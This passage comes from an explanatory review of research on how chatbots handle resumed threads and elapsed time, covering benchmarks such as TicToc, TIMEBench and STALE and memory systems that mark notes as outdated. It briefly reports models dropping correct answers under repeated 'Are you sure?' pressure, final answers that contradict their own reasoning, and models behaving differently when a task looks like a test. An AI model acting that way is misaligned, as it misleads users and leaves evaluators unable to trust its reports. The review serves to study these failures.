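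The comparison shows that a model can read this exact thread, with its preparation notes and its old plan for tonight, and answer sensibly, so the thread's content doesn't excuse the errors. V4.1-Flash answered sensibly without a stated comparison, and hy3 nearly always did.

The scores for advice mostly follow the same ranking. Among the 88 replies in which a model had called the clock, the judge accepted 41, including 18 of 20 from V4.1-Flash and 3 of 23 from V4-Flash. It rejected all 41 replies that framed the appointment as upcoming, because under the rubric, preparing someone for an expired appointment was enough to fail. It accepted 41 of the 47 replies that avoided this error, so models that didn't treat the old plan as current could generally suggest something suitable for the evening.

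### Three explanations, and what the data say about them

Su and colleagues suggest three mechanisms. Their experiment was not designed to distinguish between them, but it provides more evidence on each than they use in their short discussion.

Su and colleagues use the term **deictic re-anchoring** for the misreading described earlier, in which a model reads "tonight" and "tomorrow" in an old note as if the note had been written on the day of return. They say the rise in errors between 30 and 120 days fits this explanation.

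This mechanism doesn't fit the results well. "Tonight" attaches to the day of return just as easily after one month as after four, so the error rate should be the same after both. The health-check reply is better evidence, since it repeats the old "tomorrow" as if it were current. But the same reply also tells the user to write down 6 May, and re-reading "tomorrow" can't turn that calendar date into a day in June. When the user named a date in the request, the errors disappeared even though the old note was still in the thread.

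Models can also shift their reference point when a question calls for it. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, gave four models a passage about dated events and a "current time", then asked them to rate how close an event was to that time on a scale from 0 to 1. When they moved the current time, the ratings were highest for events at the new time and fell for earlier and later ones, at least within about 50 years. Their task asks directly about time, which the question about the evening does not. Re-anchoring may well produce some of the errors, but the models can avoid it. A follow-up experiment could test this by replacing "tonight" in the note with "the evening of 1 March" and counting the remaining errors.

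The user wants to know what to do this evening, and the thread contains a concrete list of things to do. A model trained to be helpful may reuse that list because it would otherwise have to come up with a plan from almost nothing. The bad replies fit this explanation. Some repeat the old plan nearly verbatim, and others give a full checklist of documents and fasting rules for an appointment that is over.

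*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models tend to stick to their previous reasoning even when new instructions have made part of it obsolete, and that a model's final answer usually closely resembles the one before it. It attributes most failures in multi-turn conversations to something in those earlier responses. The resumed threads are only partly comparable, because there the model is reusing booking records and notes.

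I would expect this explanation to do best of the three in a proper test, but that test has yet to happen.

Testing this explanation would take a thread without the checklist, or a question that the checklist doesn't answer. The explanation would also have to account for hy3 and V4.1-Flash, which had the same checklist and mostly did not use it.

One possible explanation is that the model has learned to call the clock routinely at the start of its turn, but then writes its advice from the old text without using the result. Su and colleagues describe "tool-calling heads" as detached from the planning of the response, though they observed only text, not any model's internals.

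The traces count against the simplest version of this, that the models ignored the clock's result. They nearly always wrote that the date had passed, which they could not have done without using that result. The models can also make the error without calling the clock. When the date was in the prompt, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock in only 30 of 168 replies, yet they made 30 errors in the 104 clearly labeled replies after the event.

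Models do not generally ignore tools, either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted tool results and found that the models often adopted them, including in 68.0% of web search cases. Some did so after stating the correct answer in their reasoning. The models in the resumed threads relied too little on a tool rather than too much, but in both cases the answer did not reflect a correct statement in the reasoning.

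The data therefore indicate that the fault occurs after the model has obtained the date and compared it with the event. They don't show why two models often fail at that point and two others seldom or never do.

### The same gap in other tests

The closest independent evidence comes from *Before You Continue* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test conversations contain a time-dependent rule, for example about medication or food handling, and the user later asks for help with something that would break it. To reply well, the model has to catch the problem without a reminder.

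For 33 of these scenarios, Dong and colleagues asked each model three things separately: how much time had passed, the user's ordinary request, and the same request with the elapsed time supplied. The models worked out the elapsed time correctly in 364 of 428 cases. In 226 of those 364 (62.1%), the same model missed the violation when it answered the ordinary request. Supplying the elapsed time corrected 119 of the 226 answers. In the other 107, the model didn't change its advice even though it could calculate the elapsed time and had been given it.

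This extends the finding to leading American models and to English, although these scenarios are not about returning to an expired plan. It also helps explain why the stated comparison did so well in the resumed threads. A model given an elapsed time still has to connect it to the rule, whereas the note in Su and colleagues' experiment stated that the event's date had passed. Dong and colleagues also found that where the time appears matters. When the system prompt gave the current time and the conversation gave the time of the event, removing the timestamps from individual messages cut the share of violations caught from 36.1% to 18.6%, even though the remaining text was enough to calculate the answer.

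A correct reasoning trace can precede a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to time. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions and then challenged their correct answers up to eight times without offering new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first changed a correct answer to a wrong one, its trace still reached the correct answer in about half of the cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one example, after a single "Are you sure?", the trace concluded C but the final answer was D.

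Li and colleagues tried regenerating the answer to match the conclusion of the trace, but this did more harm than good because a trace written under pressure also contained the wrong option. Switching the reasoning off made the model give in more often. Nobody was pressing the models to change their answers about the check-up, so the cause there may be different, but an operator who wants the answer to follow the trace should not assume that a simple instruction will be enough.

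Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a gap at an earlier step, when a model decides whether to call a tool. Signals inside four small models often indicated that a question called for a tool, and most mismatches between tool need and tool use arose because the model didn't act on that signal. In the resumed threads, the models with visible reasoning had little trouble with this step. When nobody had given them the date, they called the clock in 157 of 168 replies. Chao and colleagues report a similar gap between finding updated information about a user and acting on it. The general pattern of models failing to act on information they have is well supported, though these tests probably don't all measure the same fault.

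### How far the result reaches

Every user in the experiment asked the same question, "How should I arrange tonight?" That question invites a plan, and the conversation already contained one. A question about the check-up itself, such as "Is there anything I still need to do about the check-up?", might have received a better answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

The retained plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow is a bigger worry. It answers the user's question almost exactly and is wrong only because of when the user wrote it. Some real threads contain a remark like this, but every thread in the experiment did. Without a version that omits the plan, it is impossible to know how much of the error rate it produced, so the 59% figure should not be taken as the chance that an ordinary resumed thread goes wrong. Comparisons between models and between arrangements hold up better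 because the plan was present in all of them.

Replies also varied somewhat from one run to the next. Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their cases, for 187 replies in total. In 35 of those cases, every reply got the same label for whether it treated the old plan as still upcoming. In the other 13, the same model with the same input sometimes kept the old plan and sometimes dropped it. A user who got a bad answer might have got a good one by asking again. It also means that a difference of two or three errors between arrangements tells us little.

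All five models come from Chinese companies. Dong and colleagues' results make it unlikely that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are immune to the wider problem, but nobody has published those companies' error rates on these threads. The paper describing the experiment appeared on 16 November 2026, and by early December nobody seems to have revised it or independently repeated the experiment. The most striking comparison is already harder to repeat, because DeepSeek retired V4-Flash on 10 September and temporarily redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash. A researcher who requests the older model from DeepSeek's own service may therefore get replies from the newer one.

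## Related tests: timestamps, fresh look-ups and hints of change

A chatbot can check some stale information itself. If a user asks about hotel rooms and reopens the thread later, the model can query the hotel again instead of relying on its old answer. It has to judge whether enough time has passed to make checking again worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues tested that judgment with TicToc, a collection of conversations they first posted in October 2025.

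### Whether to look again

TicToc contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the model has already used a tool, such as a flight search, and the user's last message asks something that the earlier result would answer if it still held. The last message never includes words like "try again now", which would reveal that the model should use the tool again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-written examples, GPT-4.1 filtered them, and people checked those that remained.

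Every conversation comes in three versions, with the same words but a different gap before the last message. The gaps are longer in scenarios where things change slowly. The table shows the average lengths.

| How fast things change | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Baggage rules, UN membership | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | Hotel rooms, flight bookings | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
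| Within seconds or minutes | Stock orders, taxi dispatch | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

In one type of item, the user books something and later asks for confirmation, for example "Am I successfully booked on the flight?" The question comes about three minutes, three hours or three days after the booking, depending on the version. After three minutes the confirmation is still in the thread, so looking it up again only adds a delay, but after three days the airline may have changed something. Only three of the test's nine gap lengths are long enough for the thread to count as resumed.

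At least five people judged each version, either choosing between a new look-up and a direct answer or saying which way they leaned. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges were confident. People wanted a look-up in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904. The test leaves out the other 46% of versions, so it covers only cases that people find clear.

A model that never looked anything up would agree with people in 63% of the remaining cases. So that this doesn't count as skill, the score, called the normalized alignment rate, gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

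$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $FN$ count the cases in which people wanted a look-up and the model did or didn't make one. $TN$ and $FP$ count the cases in which people wanted a direct answer and the model did or didn't give one. If $a$ is the model's look-up rate when people want a look-up, and $b$ is its rate when they don't, the formula reduces to

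$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A model scores 50% if it always looks things up, never does, or chooses at random. To score 65%, it has to look things up 30 percentage points more often when people want it to than when they don't.

None of the 18 models managed that. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, as expected, because the three versions of each conversation contain identical text. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family improved noticeably, but all 18 stayed under 65%.

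With timestamps, most models looked things up more often in general, including when people thought it pointless. If $a$ and $b$ rise by the same amount, the score doesn't change. Cheng and colleagues also tried writing the elapsed time into the text, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most about four points, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't explain the poor scores either.

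### What the models went by instead

The models looked things up more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. This remained true among conversations with similar gaps, of about three minutes or about three days. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough guide to how old the information is. But a long conversation also usually contains more tool calls, and a model may just continue that pattern. The experiment doesn't exclude this explanation.

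Both habits fail in a resumed thread because a gap in time adds no turns or tool calls. A four-message chat about baggage rules looks just as recent three months later.

The Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their reasoning traces. Depending on the model, between 1% and 3% of the traces contained a timestamp, and between 9% and 16% contained any word about time. In TicToc, then, the models usually didn't compare the times at all, whereas the models in the check-up threads wrote that the date had passed and then prepared the user for the event anyway.

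The smallest Qwen3 models sometimes contradicted their own reasoning traces. In about 25% of cases, Qwen3-1.7B called a tool after concluding that it should answer directly, compared with about 2% for the three largest models. Switching reasoning on brought little or no improvement at any model size.

The comparison between people and models is a little unfair because the human judges had more help. They saw a badge showing the elapsed time, and their instructions told them to weigh it against how quickly the information changes. They also saw all three time gaps for each conversation together. In the main test, the models got bare timestamps, with no hint that the time mattered.

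Cheng and colleagues' experiments with prompts come closer to a fair comparison. A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, such as a houseplant moisture sensor, where soil that was wet at the last reading needs measuring again after four days but not after five minutes. This prompt substantially improved OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the others. The two OpenAI models could evidently make much of this judgment once the prompt made clear that it was wanted.

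*BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that search the web. A user asks for a recommendation, such as an itinerary, when a recent event has ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum that has temporarily closed. Systems did up to 27.5 percentage points worse on these requests than when asked about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, the system had not directly searched for whether the relevant fact had changed. The outdated assumption need not come from an old conversation, but the missing check is the same, and the systems could do it when asked.

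In a resumed thread, the model can look up a hotel room or an air fare again, but no tool can check whether the user's knee still hurts.

### Training as a remedy

Cheng and colleagues also trained five small open models on people's judgments. They used direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model two possible responses to the same conversation and shifts its probabilities toward the one people preferred. For a conversation $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, training reduces

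$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \delta\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $\delta$ controls how far apart training has to move the probabilities of the two responses. It is 1.5 when all the judges firmly agreed and 0 when their scores balanced out, so training pushes hardest when the judges' preference was clear.

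All five models improved by a large margin. None of the 26 test scenarios appeared among the 50 training scenarios, so the models hadn't simply memorized that stock prices go out of date quickly. Because the score penalizes needless look-ups as well as missed ones, a model couldn't have improved just by checking everything. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it's unclear how much a far larger model would gain.

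Das trained models to respond to time in conversation more broadly. His method, TIME, uses the time tags mentioned earlier and "ticks", the entries that contain only a time. In one example, a user has been studying late at night, and the next entry is a tick at 8:35 a.m. The model reasons that the user probably fell asleep, says good morning and offers more help.

An ordinary chatbot waits for the user, so it has no reason to write at 8:35. Ticks would be useful mainly for an assistant that sends the first message. When a user resumes an old thread, the tag on their message gives the same information as a tick.

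TIME also trains the model to reason in short bursts anywhere in its reply, whenever something in the conversation suggests that an assumption needs checking. The Qwen3 models went through four stages of training. They first learned the format from single messages, then trained on two-turn conversations with gaps and ticks, and then on longer conversations that covered both adding these bursts and leaving them out. The last stage used only 128 conversations, which Das wrote by hand to be as varied as possible.

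Das built TIMEBench to measure the result, using 77 short conversations in seven categories. In one, a user writes at 18:53 that they are about to see the 7 p.m. showing of *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, and asks for a quick summary of the previous film without spoilers for this one. At 00:59 the user asks which of the three Spider-Men is the strongest. To pass, the model must assume the user has probably seen the film by now.

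The smallest trained model noted the late hour, inferred that the user had seen the film and discussed it freely. It also credited Andrew Garfield with a trilogy of Spider-Man films, though he starred in only two. The error didn't affect the score, which measures awareness of time and not the quality of the advice.

Each model answered every item ten times. Training raised the overall score of Qwen3-32B, the largest model, from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100. The "time gap awareness" category, which is the closest to a resumed thread, has 11 conversations, so each model gave 110 replies in it. In the table, "before" means the original model with reasoning switched on. The timestamps were present both before and after training.

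| Model | Overall score before | Overall score after | Gap replies passed before | Gap replies passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 52.6 | 3 of 110 | 63 of 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 59.9 | 1 of 110 | 71 of 110 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 64.8 | 5 of 110 | 68 of 110 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.4 | 64.8 | 4 of 110 | 64 of 110 |

The original models almost never passed the tests with gaps, and larger models did no better. The exact rates after training are uncertain because there were only 11 conversations. The 95% interval for the 32B model is 40% to 75%, but even 40% is far above its rate before training.

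The 32B model improved most in the second stage of training, which showed it conversations interrupted by gaps. After the first stage it could read the time tags but passed only 4 of the 110 gap replies. After the second it passed 65. The third stage put more emphasis on restraint, and the number fell to 49 before the last stage brought it back to 64. Training a model to skip unnecessary checks can evidently make it skip some useful ones too. A chatbot faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to ask about a gap.

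Das built both the method and the test, which matters when interpreting the scores. The models hadn't seen the test conversations, but the training was partly meant to teach them to recognize gaps. The scoring was also generous. The judge, GPT-5.2, received only the reply and the pass condition, and any evidence that the model was aware of the gap was enough to pass. In the Spider-Man item, a remark in the reasoning was enough. A model can be aware of a gap and still give unsuitable advice, as with the expired appointments.

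Models don't lose points in the gap category for mentioning the gap unnecessarily, either. Scores for using time zones also fell, from 92.7 to 81.8 for the 32B model and by between 20 and 28 points for the smaller models.

Still, in both training experiments, models that had the necessary dates but largely failed to use them learned to use them much better. Das trained his on a single graphics card. Neither study shows how often the trained models would give good advice to someone returning to a real thread.

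### When a later remark changes an older fact

STALE, the test by Chao and colleagues from May 2026, covers cases where the thread itself contains a clue that a fact is out of date. Each of its 400 scenarios has an old remark and a newer one that only implies the old one no longer holds. The researchers place both among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

In half of the scenarios, the two remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who has given Seattle as their home later talks about getting the utilities connected at a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when the user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The test asks three separate questions about each scenario. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the models tested on their own, and from OpenAI's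 GPT-5.4.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, linked fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you make a maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

The overall scores were 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7% for GPT-5.4. The question that presupposes the old fact lowers both scores. Without it, Gemini's average would be about 72% and GPT-5.4's about 22%. That question is also the least realistic of the three in a personal chat, because people with a broken leg know that they aren't cycling.

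The request for a commute plan is the closest to what a returning user might type. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 points lower on the same fact, and 14 points lower on a linked fact, when it had to use the change in a plan than when it answered a direct question about it. This result also shows a gap between knowing about a change and acting on it, though the questions are separate and the test doesn't follow a single answer from start to finish.

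Some of the implied changes are debatable. In one example from the paper, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. Experts checked every scenario, but in a case like this a good assistant might reasonably ask whether the user has moved before assuming so.

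A careful reader could answer every STALE question correctly without a clock, because the evidence is in the text. The knee thread contains no such evidence. The 55.2% result therefore doesn't directly measure performance on threads like it, only on those in which the user hints at a change.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (December 2026) reports even lower scores on hints. It tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models did almost perfectly when users said outright that a preference had changed. When an event only implied the change, they were right in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people. These scores are below chance, which means the models consistently favored the old preference rather than guessing.

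Barlark also reports that accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the same exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. If that holds up, tests like STALE may partly measure how models behave in tests. With the ordinary framing, however, models began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. Similarly, a model that stops treating a past appointment as upcoming may start assuming that the user went. An AI model wrote the Barlark article, so its figures deserve less trust than those from the other studies here.

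*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) studies preferences that have become doubtful, comparing replies when a preference is settled, uncertain or revised. People wanted the assistant to act on a settled preference, ask about an uncertain one and change course when a preference was revised, but models mostly kept acting on the original preference in all three cases. With unfamiliar users and styles of conversation, training that rewarded the approach people preferred closed a third of the gap that remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

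### Old text next to new text

Resuming a thread puts the old messages back in the model's context, which can do harm even when the thread contains an explicit correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers meant newer facts. For 74 questions, they compared a set containing the current fact and three irrelevant ones with a set in which an outdated version of that fact replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

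Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly with the first set and 33 with the second. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 74 to 65. Every new error repeated the outdated fact. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many of its "outdated" facts are actually true. In one item, the first statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update changes this to Thomas Kyd. The models may have been relying on their training as much as on the older statement.

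Mentioning an old preference again can also lead to errors. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user changes a preference, for example from jazz to rock, and in some conversations later says "I am still thinking about" the old choice when comparing options. Among conversations with a single change, the answers gave the current preference in 25 of 120 cases with the remark and in 88 of 120 without it. Some of the 95 errors with the remark seem forgivable, since a person might also take it as a sign of second thoughts.

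One remedy is to mark old information as outdated before anyone asks about it, as Chao and colleagues' memory system, CUPMEM, does. When a new message arrives, CUPMEM looks for older notes that the message might affect, including notes on other subjects, and decides whether each is still valid. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the other memory systems they tested scored below 10%. LightMem, the best of them, often retrieved the new evidence but still answered from the old.

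CUPMEM did best on the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. It scored 32% and 43% on the ordinary requests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so marking a note as outdated doesn't ensure that the model plans around it. As with TIME, the same team designed both the test and the system.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, track changes through explicit links between notes. If a hotel sells out, the system marks the old note about available rooms as superseded and flags a claim that relied on it as needing verification. Without this step, wrong final answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, though chance could explain the difference. The researchers supplied the links themselves, whereas a real chatbot would have to work them out from the conversation.

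Both systems have the same weakness when a thread resumes. They revise old notes only when new information arrives, and none arrives during a gap. An operator could instead have the software check the calendar and mark the doctor's visit as "needs verification" once 5 March had passed. That label would fit quite well for an event whose date has passed but whose outcome is unknown.

### Why timestamps help in one test and not in another

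In the study of expired appointments, putting the current date in the prompt removed more than half of the errors. In TicToc, every model still scored within 15 points of chance when given timestamps. The results probably differ mainly because the two tests require different kinds of judgment.

A model can tell that an appointment on 6 May is over on 5 June by comparing the dates. TicToc conversations don't include when a hotel's list of free rooms goes out of date, so the model has to know roughly how fast rooms sell and decide how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier calculation, a timestamp supplies the length of the gap $t$ but not the half-life $h$ or how bad a mistake would be, $L$. This would also explain why writing out the elapsed time made so little difference in TicToc. It only saves the models a subtraction, whereas the note in the appointment study gave them the conclusion.

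The two tests also score caution differently. A model that becomes more cautious whenever it sees a timestamp will drop some expired appointments and improve on the appointment test. In TicToc, the same caution causes needless look-ups, which cancel out the gain. Much of the gain in the appointment study came from a single model.

The TIMEBench results don't fit either explanation neatly. Many of the benchmark's time gaps should be easy to notice, but the original Qwen3 models failed almost every time even though they were given the timestamps. They seem not to have treated the timestamps as relevant until they were trained to.

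Newer models have since replaced all those named in the three main studies. TicToc used models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and o4-mini. TIMEBench used only Qwen3, which Alibaba followed with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. STALE is more recent, but the models it used include GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The effects that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgment. Deciding when old information needs checking seems closer to the effects that lasted, but that is a guess until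 someone repeats these tests.

The best evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. In Dong and colleagues' test, which included several newer models, models often failed to give correct advice even when they had estimated the elapsed time correctly. Pruthi found in October 2026 that systems still failed to check for changes they could easily have found. The exact scores from TicToc, TIMEBench and STALE shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, but the underlying problem clearly remained in late 2026.

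## Asking about what the user said they would do

A chatbot can also let a returning user down by not asking about plans they mentioned earlier. Suppose that on 2 March a user asks for a revision timetable and mentions three plans: a chemistry exam on the 12th, a job interview "sometime next week", and giving up drinking from the next day. On 23 March the user reopens the thread and asks for a quick dinner recipe. The model gives only the recipe. The reply contains no errors, but a friend who had heard those plans would probably have asked about at least one.

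To follow up on a user's plan, a model has to notice the plan, work out when it was due, judge what has probably happened since, and decide whether to bring it up.

Plans can be hard to notice because people rarely label them. A user might mention an exam only to explain why they need a timetable. Other remarks sound like plans but aren't. "I should really drink less" may just be a grumble, and users would find it tiresome if a model followed up on every remark like that.

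The interview was due between 9 and 13 March, but as with "Thursday" in the knee thread, the chatbot can't work out when "next week" was without the date of the message. The drinking plan has a start date but no end date, so there is no date after which the chatbot can assume it is over.

Judging what has happened takes some knowledge of how exams, interviews and attempts to quit drinking usually go. By 23 March the exam is over, but the mark may not be out. The interview is probably over too, and the employer may still be deciding. The user may have gone almost three weeks without a drink, abandoned the plan on the first weekend or never started. The exam and the interview are passed-unresolved. The drinking plan doesn't quite fit that definition, though its outcome is also unknown.

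*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable rule for the last step. Its assistants watch and listen through wearable devices, and they are meant to speak up only if the person formed an intention, has not yet resolved it, and can act on it now. As far as the thread shows, all three plans meet the first two conditions. The third depends on the new request. A request for a plain pasta recipe gives no reason to bring up any of the plans, but if the user asks for coq au vin, which is made with wine, the drinking plan is directly relevant.

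The expired-appointment experiment didn't test any of this, because a reply could meet Su and colleagues' standard without asking how the check-up went.

### Dialogue research from 2022 and 2023

Researchers studied conversations with gaps before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Multi-Session Chat, a dataset that Xu and colleagues (a different team) published in 2022, contains conversations that crowdworkers wrote in several sessions, with stated gaps of one to seven hours or days between them. The topics came from fixed facts about invented characters, such as owning six cats, which gave the speakers little news to exchange. Different workers sometimes wrote successive sessions, and many sessions continued straight from the last one. Telling a model the length of the gap barely changed its performance.

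Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2023) give that account of the earlier dataset in *Mind the Gap Between Conversations for Improved Long-Term Dialogue Generation*. They built their own dataset, GapChat, to try to fix the earlier one's problems. Crowdworkers chatted in pairs, and each was given an invented life as a timeline of events, such as a cookery course or a house move, with the time each event takes. The pair exchanged at least 20 messages, then moved the clock forward by a random interval of between 10 minutes and a year. The software told each worker what had happened in their invented life since the last session, sometimes only "No significant progress". A pair could therefore act out a six-month gap in one sitting. The dataset has 2,650 sessions.

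In the main example, someone mentions a doctoral thesis and a book reading, then returns two hours later. A model that takes the gap into account asks about the reading, while one that ignores it asks whether the thesis has progressed, which is irritating after two hours.

To get this behaviour, they had ChatGPT list the unfinished events in the old conversation and estimate how long each usually takes. The software then computed a progress label. If an event takes time $D$ and the gap lasted $t$, the label is in effect

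$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{D}\right)$$

expressed in quarters. Six weeks into a two-month effort to get a driving licence, for example, the label is "3/4 finished". The alternative was a schedule, which split the event into steps and listed those that would fit into the gap as done.

Raters compared each model's conversations with those of a baseline model trained on GapChat but given no information about time. In the table, a score above zero means raters preferred the model to the baseline. The rows give scores for ChatGPT, which always had the old conversation and the list of events.

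| What else ChatGPT received | Naturalness | Relevance | Awareness of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 1.0 | 20.3 |
| Length of the gap | 10.5 | 3.1 | 16.7 |
| Progress labels | 18.1 | 15.4 | 38.8 |
| Schedules | 15.8 | 12.3 | 47.8 |
| Labels and schedules | 18.3 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

Telling ChatGPT only the length of the gap mostly improved its greetings and goodbyes. It became much better at choosing what to ask about only when the software had already worked out what the gap meant for each event. Three years later, Su and colleagues' models showed the same pattern with expired appointments, where stating the comparison helped far more than giving only a date.

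Some of the improvement in ratings comes from the design of the evaluation. Raters saw the events and the gap, and one of their questions was which speaker asked annoying questions about events with no significant progress. A model that receives the label "no significant progress" has more or less been told which events to avoid asking about. The same objection applies to a manual check of 60 pairs of consecutive sessions, in which the baseline chose suitable events to discuss in 17 pairs and a small model with progress labels did so in 46.

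The formula also marks the book reading as finished after two hours whether or not the user went. A plan to stop drinking has no sensible $D$. A label like this is useful for ruling out questions that are too early, but the model still has to ask what happened.

Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) instead prioritized scale in *Conversation Chronicles*. They linked short event descriptions into chains of five and had ChatGPT write a conversation for each event, producing a million sessions. A randomly chosen interval separates consecutive sessions, ranging from "a few hours later" to "a couple of years later". Raters gave 5,000 of the five-session episodes an average of 4.46 out of 5 for how well the conversations reflected these intervals. Raters also preferred the dataset to Multi-Session Chat on every quality they compared.

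The team used vague phrases because small differences in time had little effect on the conversations. That's reasonable for two old classmates catching up, but not for the chemistry exam, where the chatbot should reply differently on 11 March than on 13 March.

### A chatbot that waits before it answers

*From What to Respond to When to Respond* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents TimelyChat, a benchmark in which the model chooses the gap itself. The model plays someone in the middle of an activity, such as walking the dog, and has to decide whether to answer at once or after a delay of between one minute and 24 hours. It then writes a message that makes sense only after that delay.

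General-purpose models did badly at deciding when to delay. The best of them, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, reached an F1 score of 0.33 (F1 penalizes both missed and needless delays, and 1 is perfect). TIMER, a 3-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task, scored 0.79. Human judges preferred TIMER's replies to GPT-4o's for fitting the elapsed time, by 54% to 22%, but found GPT-4o's more natural, by 57% to 19%.

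This tests the model's own pauses, so it gives little direct evidence about a user who comes back. Its results are discouraging, though, for small models trained on the older datasets Multi-Session Chat, Conversation Chronicles and GapChat. These models scored between 1.02 and 1.05 on a five-point scale for fitting their replies to the elapsed time, and they often just produced a greeting. The test's delays were all under a day, much shorter than many of the gaps in two of those datasets, but training on conversations with gaps evidently didn't teach these models to account for elapsed time in general.

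### Remembering to act at the right moment

More recent work treats follow-up as prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists use to study the effects of ageing. The model plays through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, picks one of three ways to carry on, and decides whether any of 81 earlier intentions is now due. These include taking asthma medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some intentions change or lapse during the week. The clock, the email inbox and other sources of information stay hidden unless the model checks them.

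The score punishes both forgetting and acting when nothing is due:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due actions the model took, $FP$ the number it took when they weren't due, and $FN$ the number of due actions it missed. According to the results tables, the eight models averaged 65.1% under the best arrangement, in which the model could switch on periodic nudges to check the hidden sources, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. The abstract, however, gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent.

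PM-Bench includes seven tasks that began on one day and came due on another, which are its closest match to a resumed conversation. Even in the best setup, the models succeeded in only half of their attempts at these tasks (28 of 56). They carried out at most 47% of the intentions that the user had rescheduled or changed. Automatic nudges every half hour helped slightly with those intentions but raised mistaken actions from 178 to 489.

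*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether a model gives reminders during an ordinary conversation. A user mentions at 13:30 that some cell samples must go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes, talks about other things, and says at 14:08 that it's time for lunch. The model should then mention the samples. In a harder version, the user also asks for a list of high-protein plant foods. Some kinds of task have a third version, in which the matter is already settled or no longer a problem and the model should not mention it.

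| Model | Reminded the user | Reminded despite another request | Stayed silent when no reminder was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

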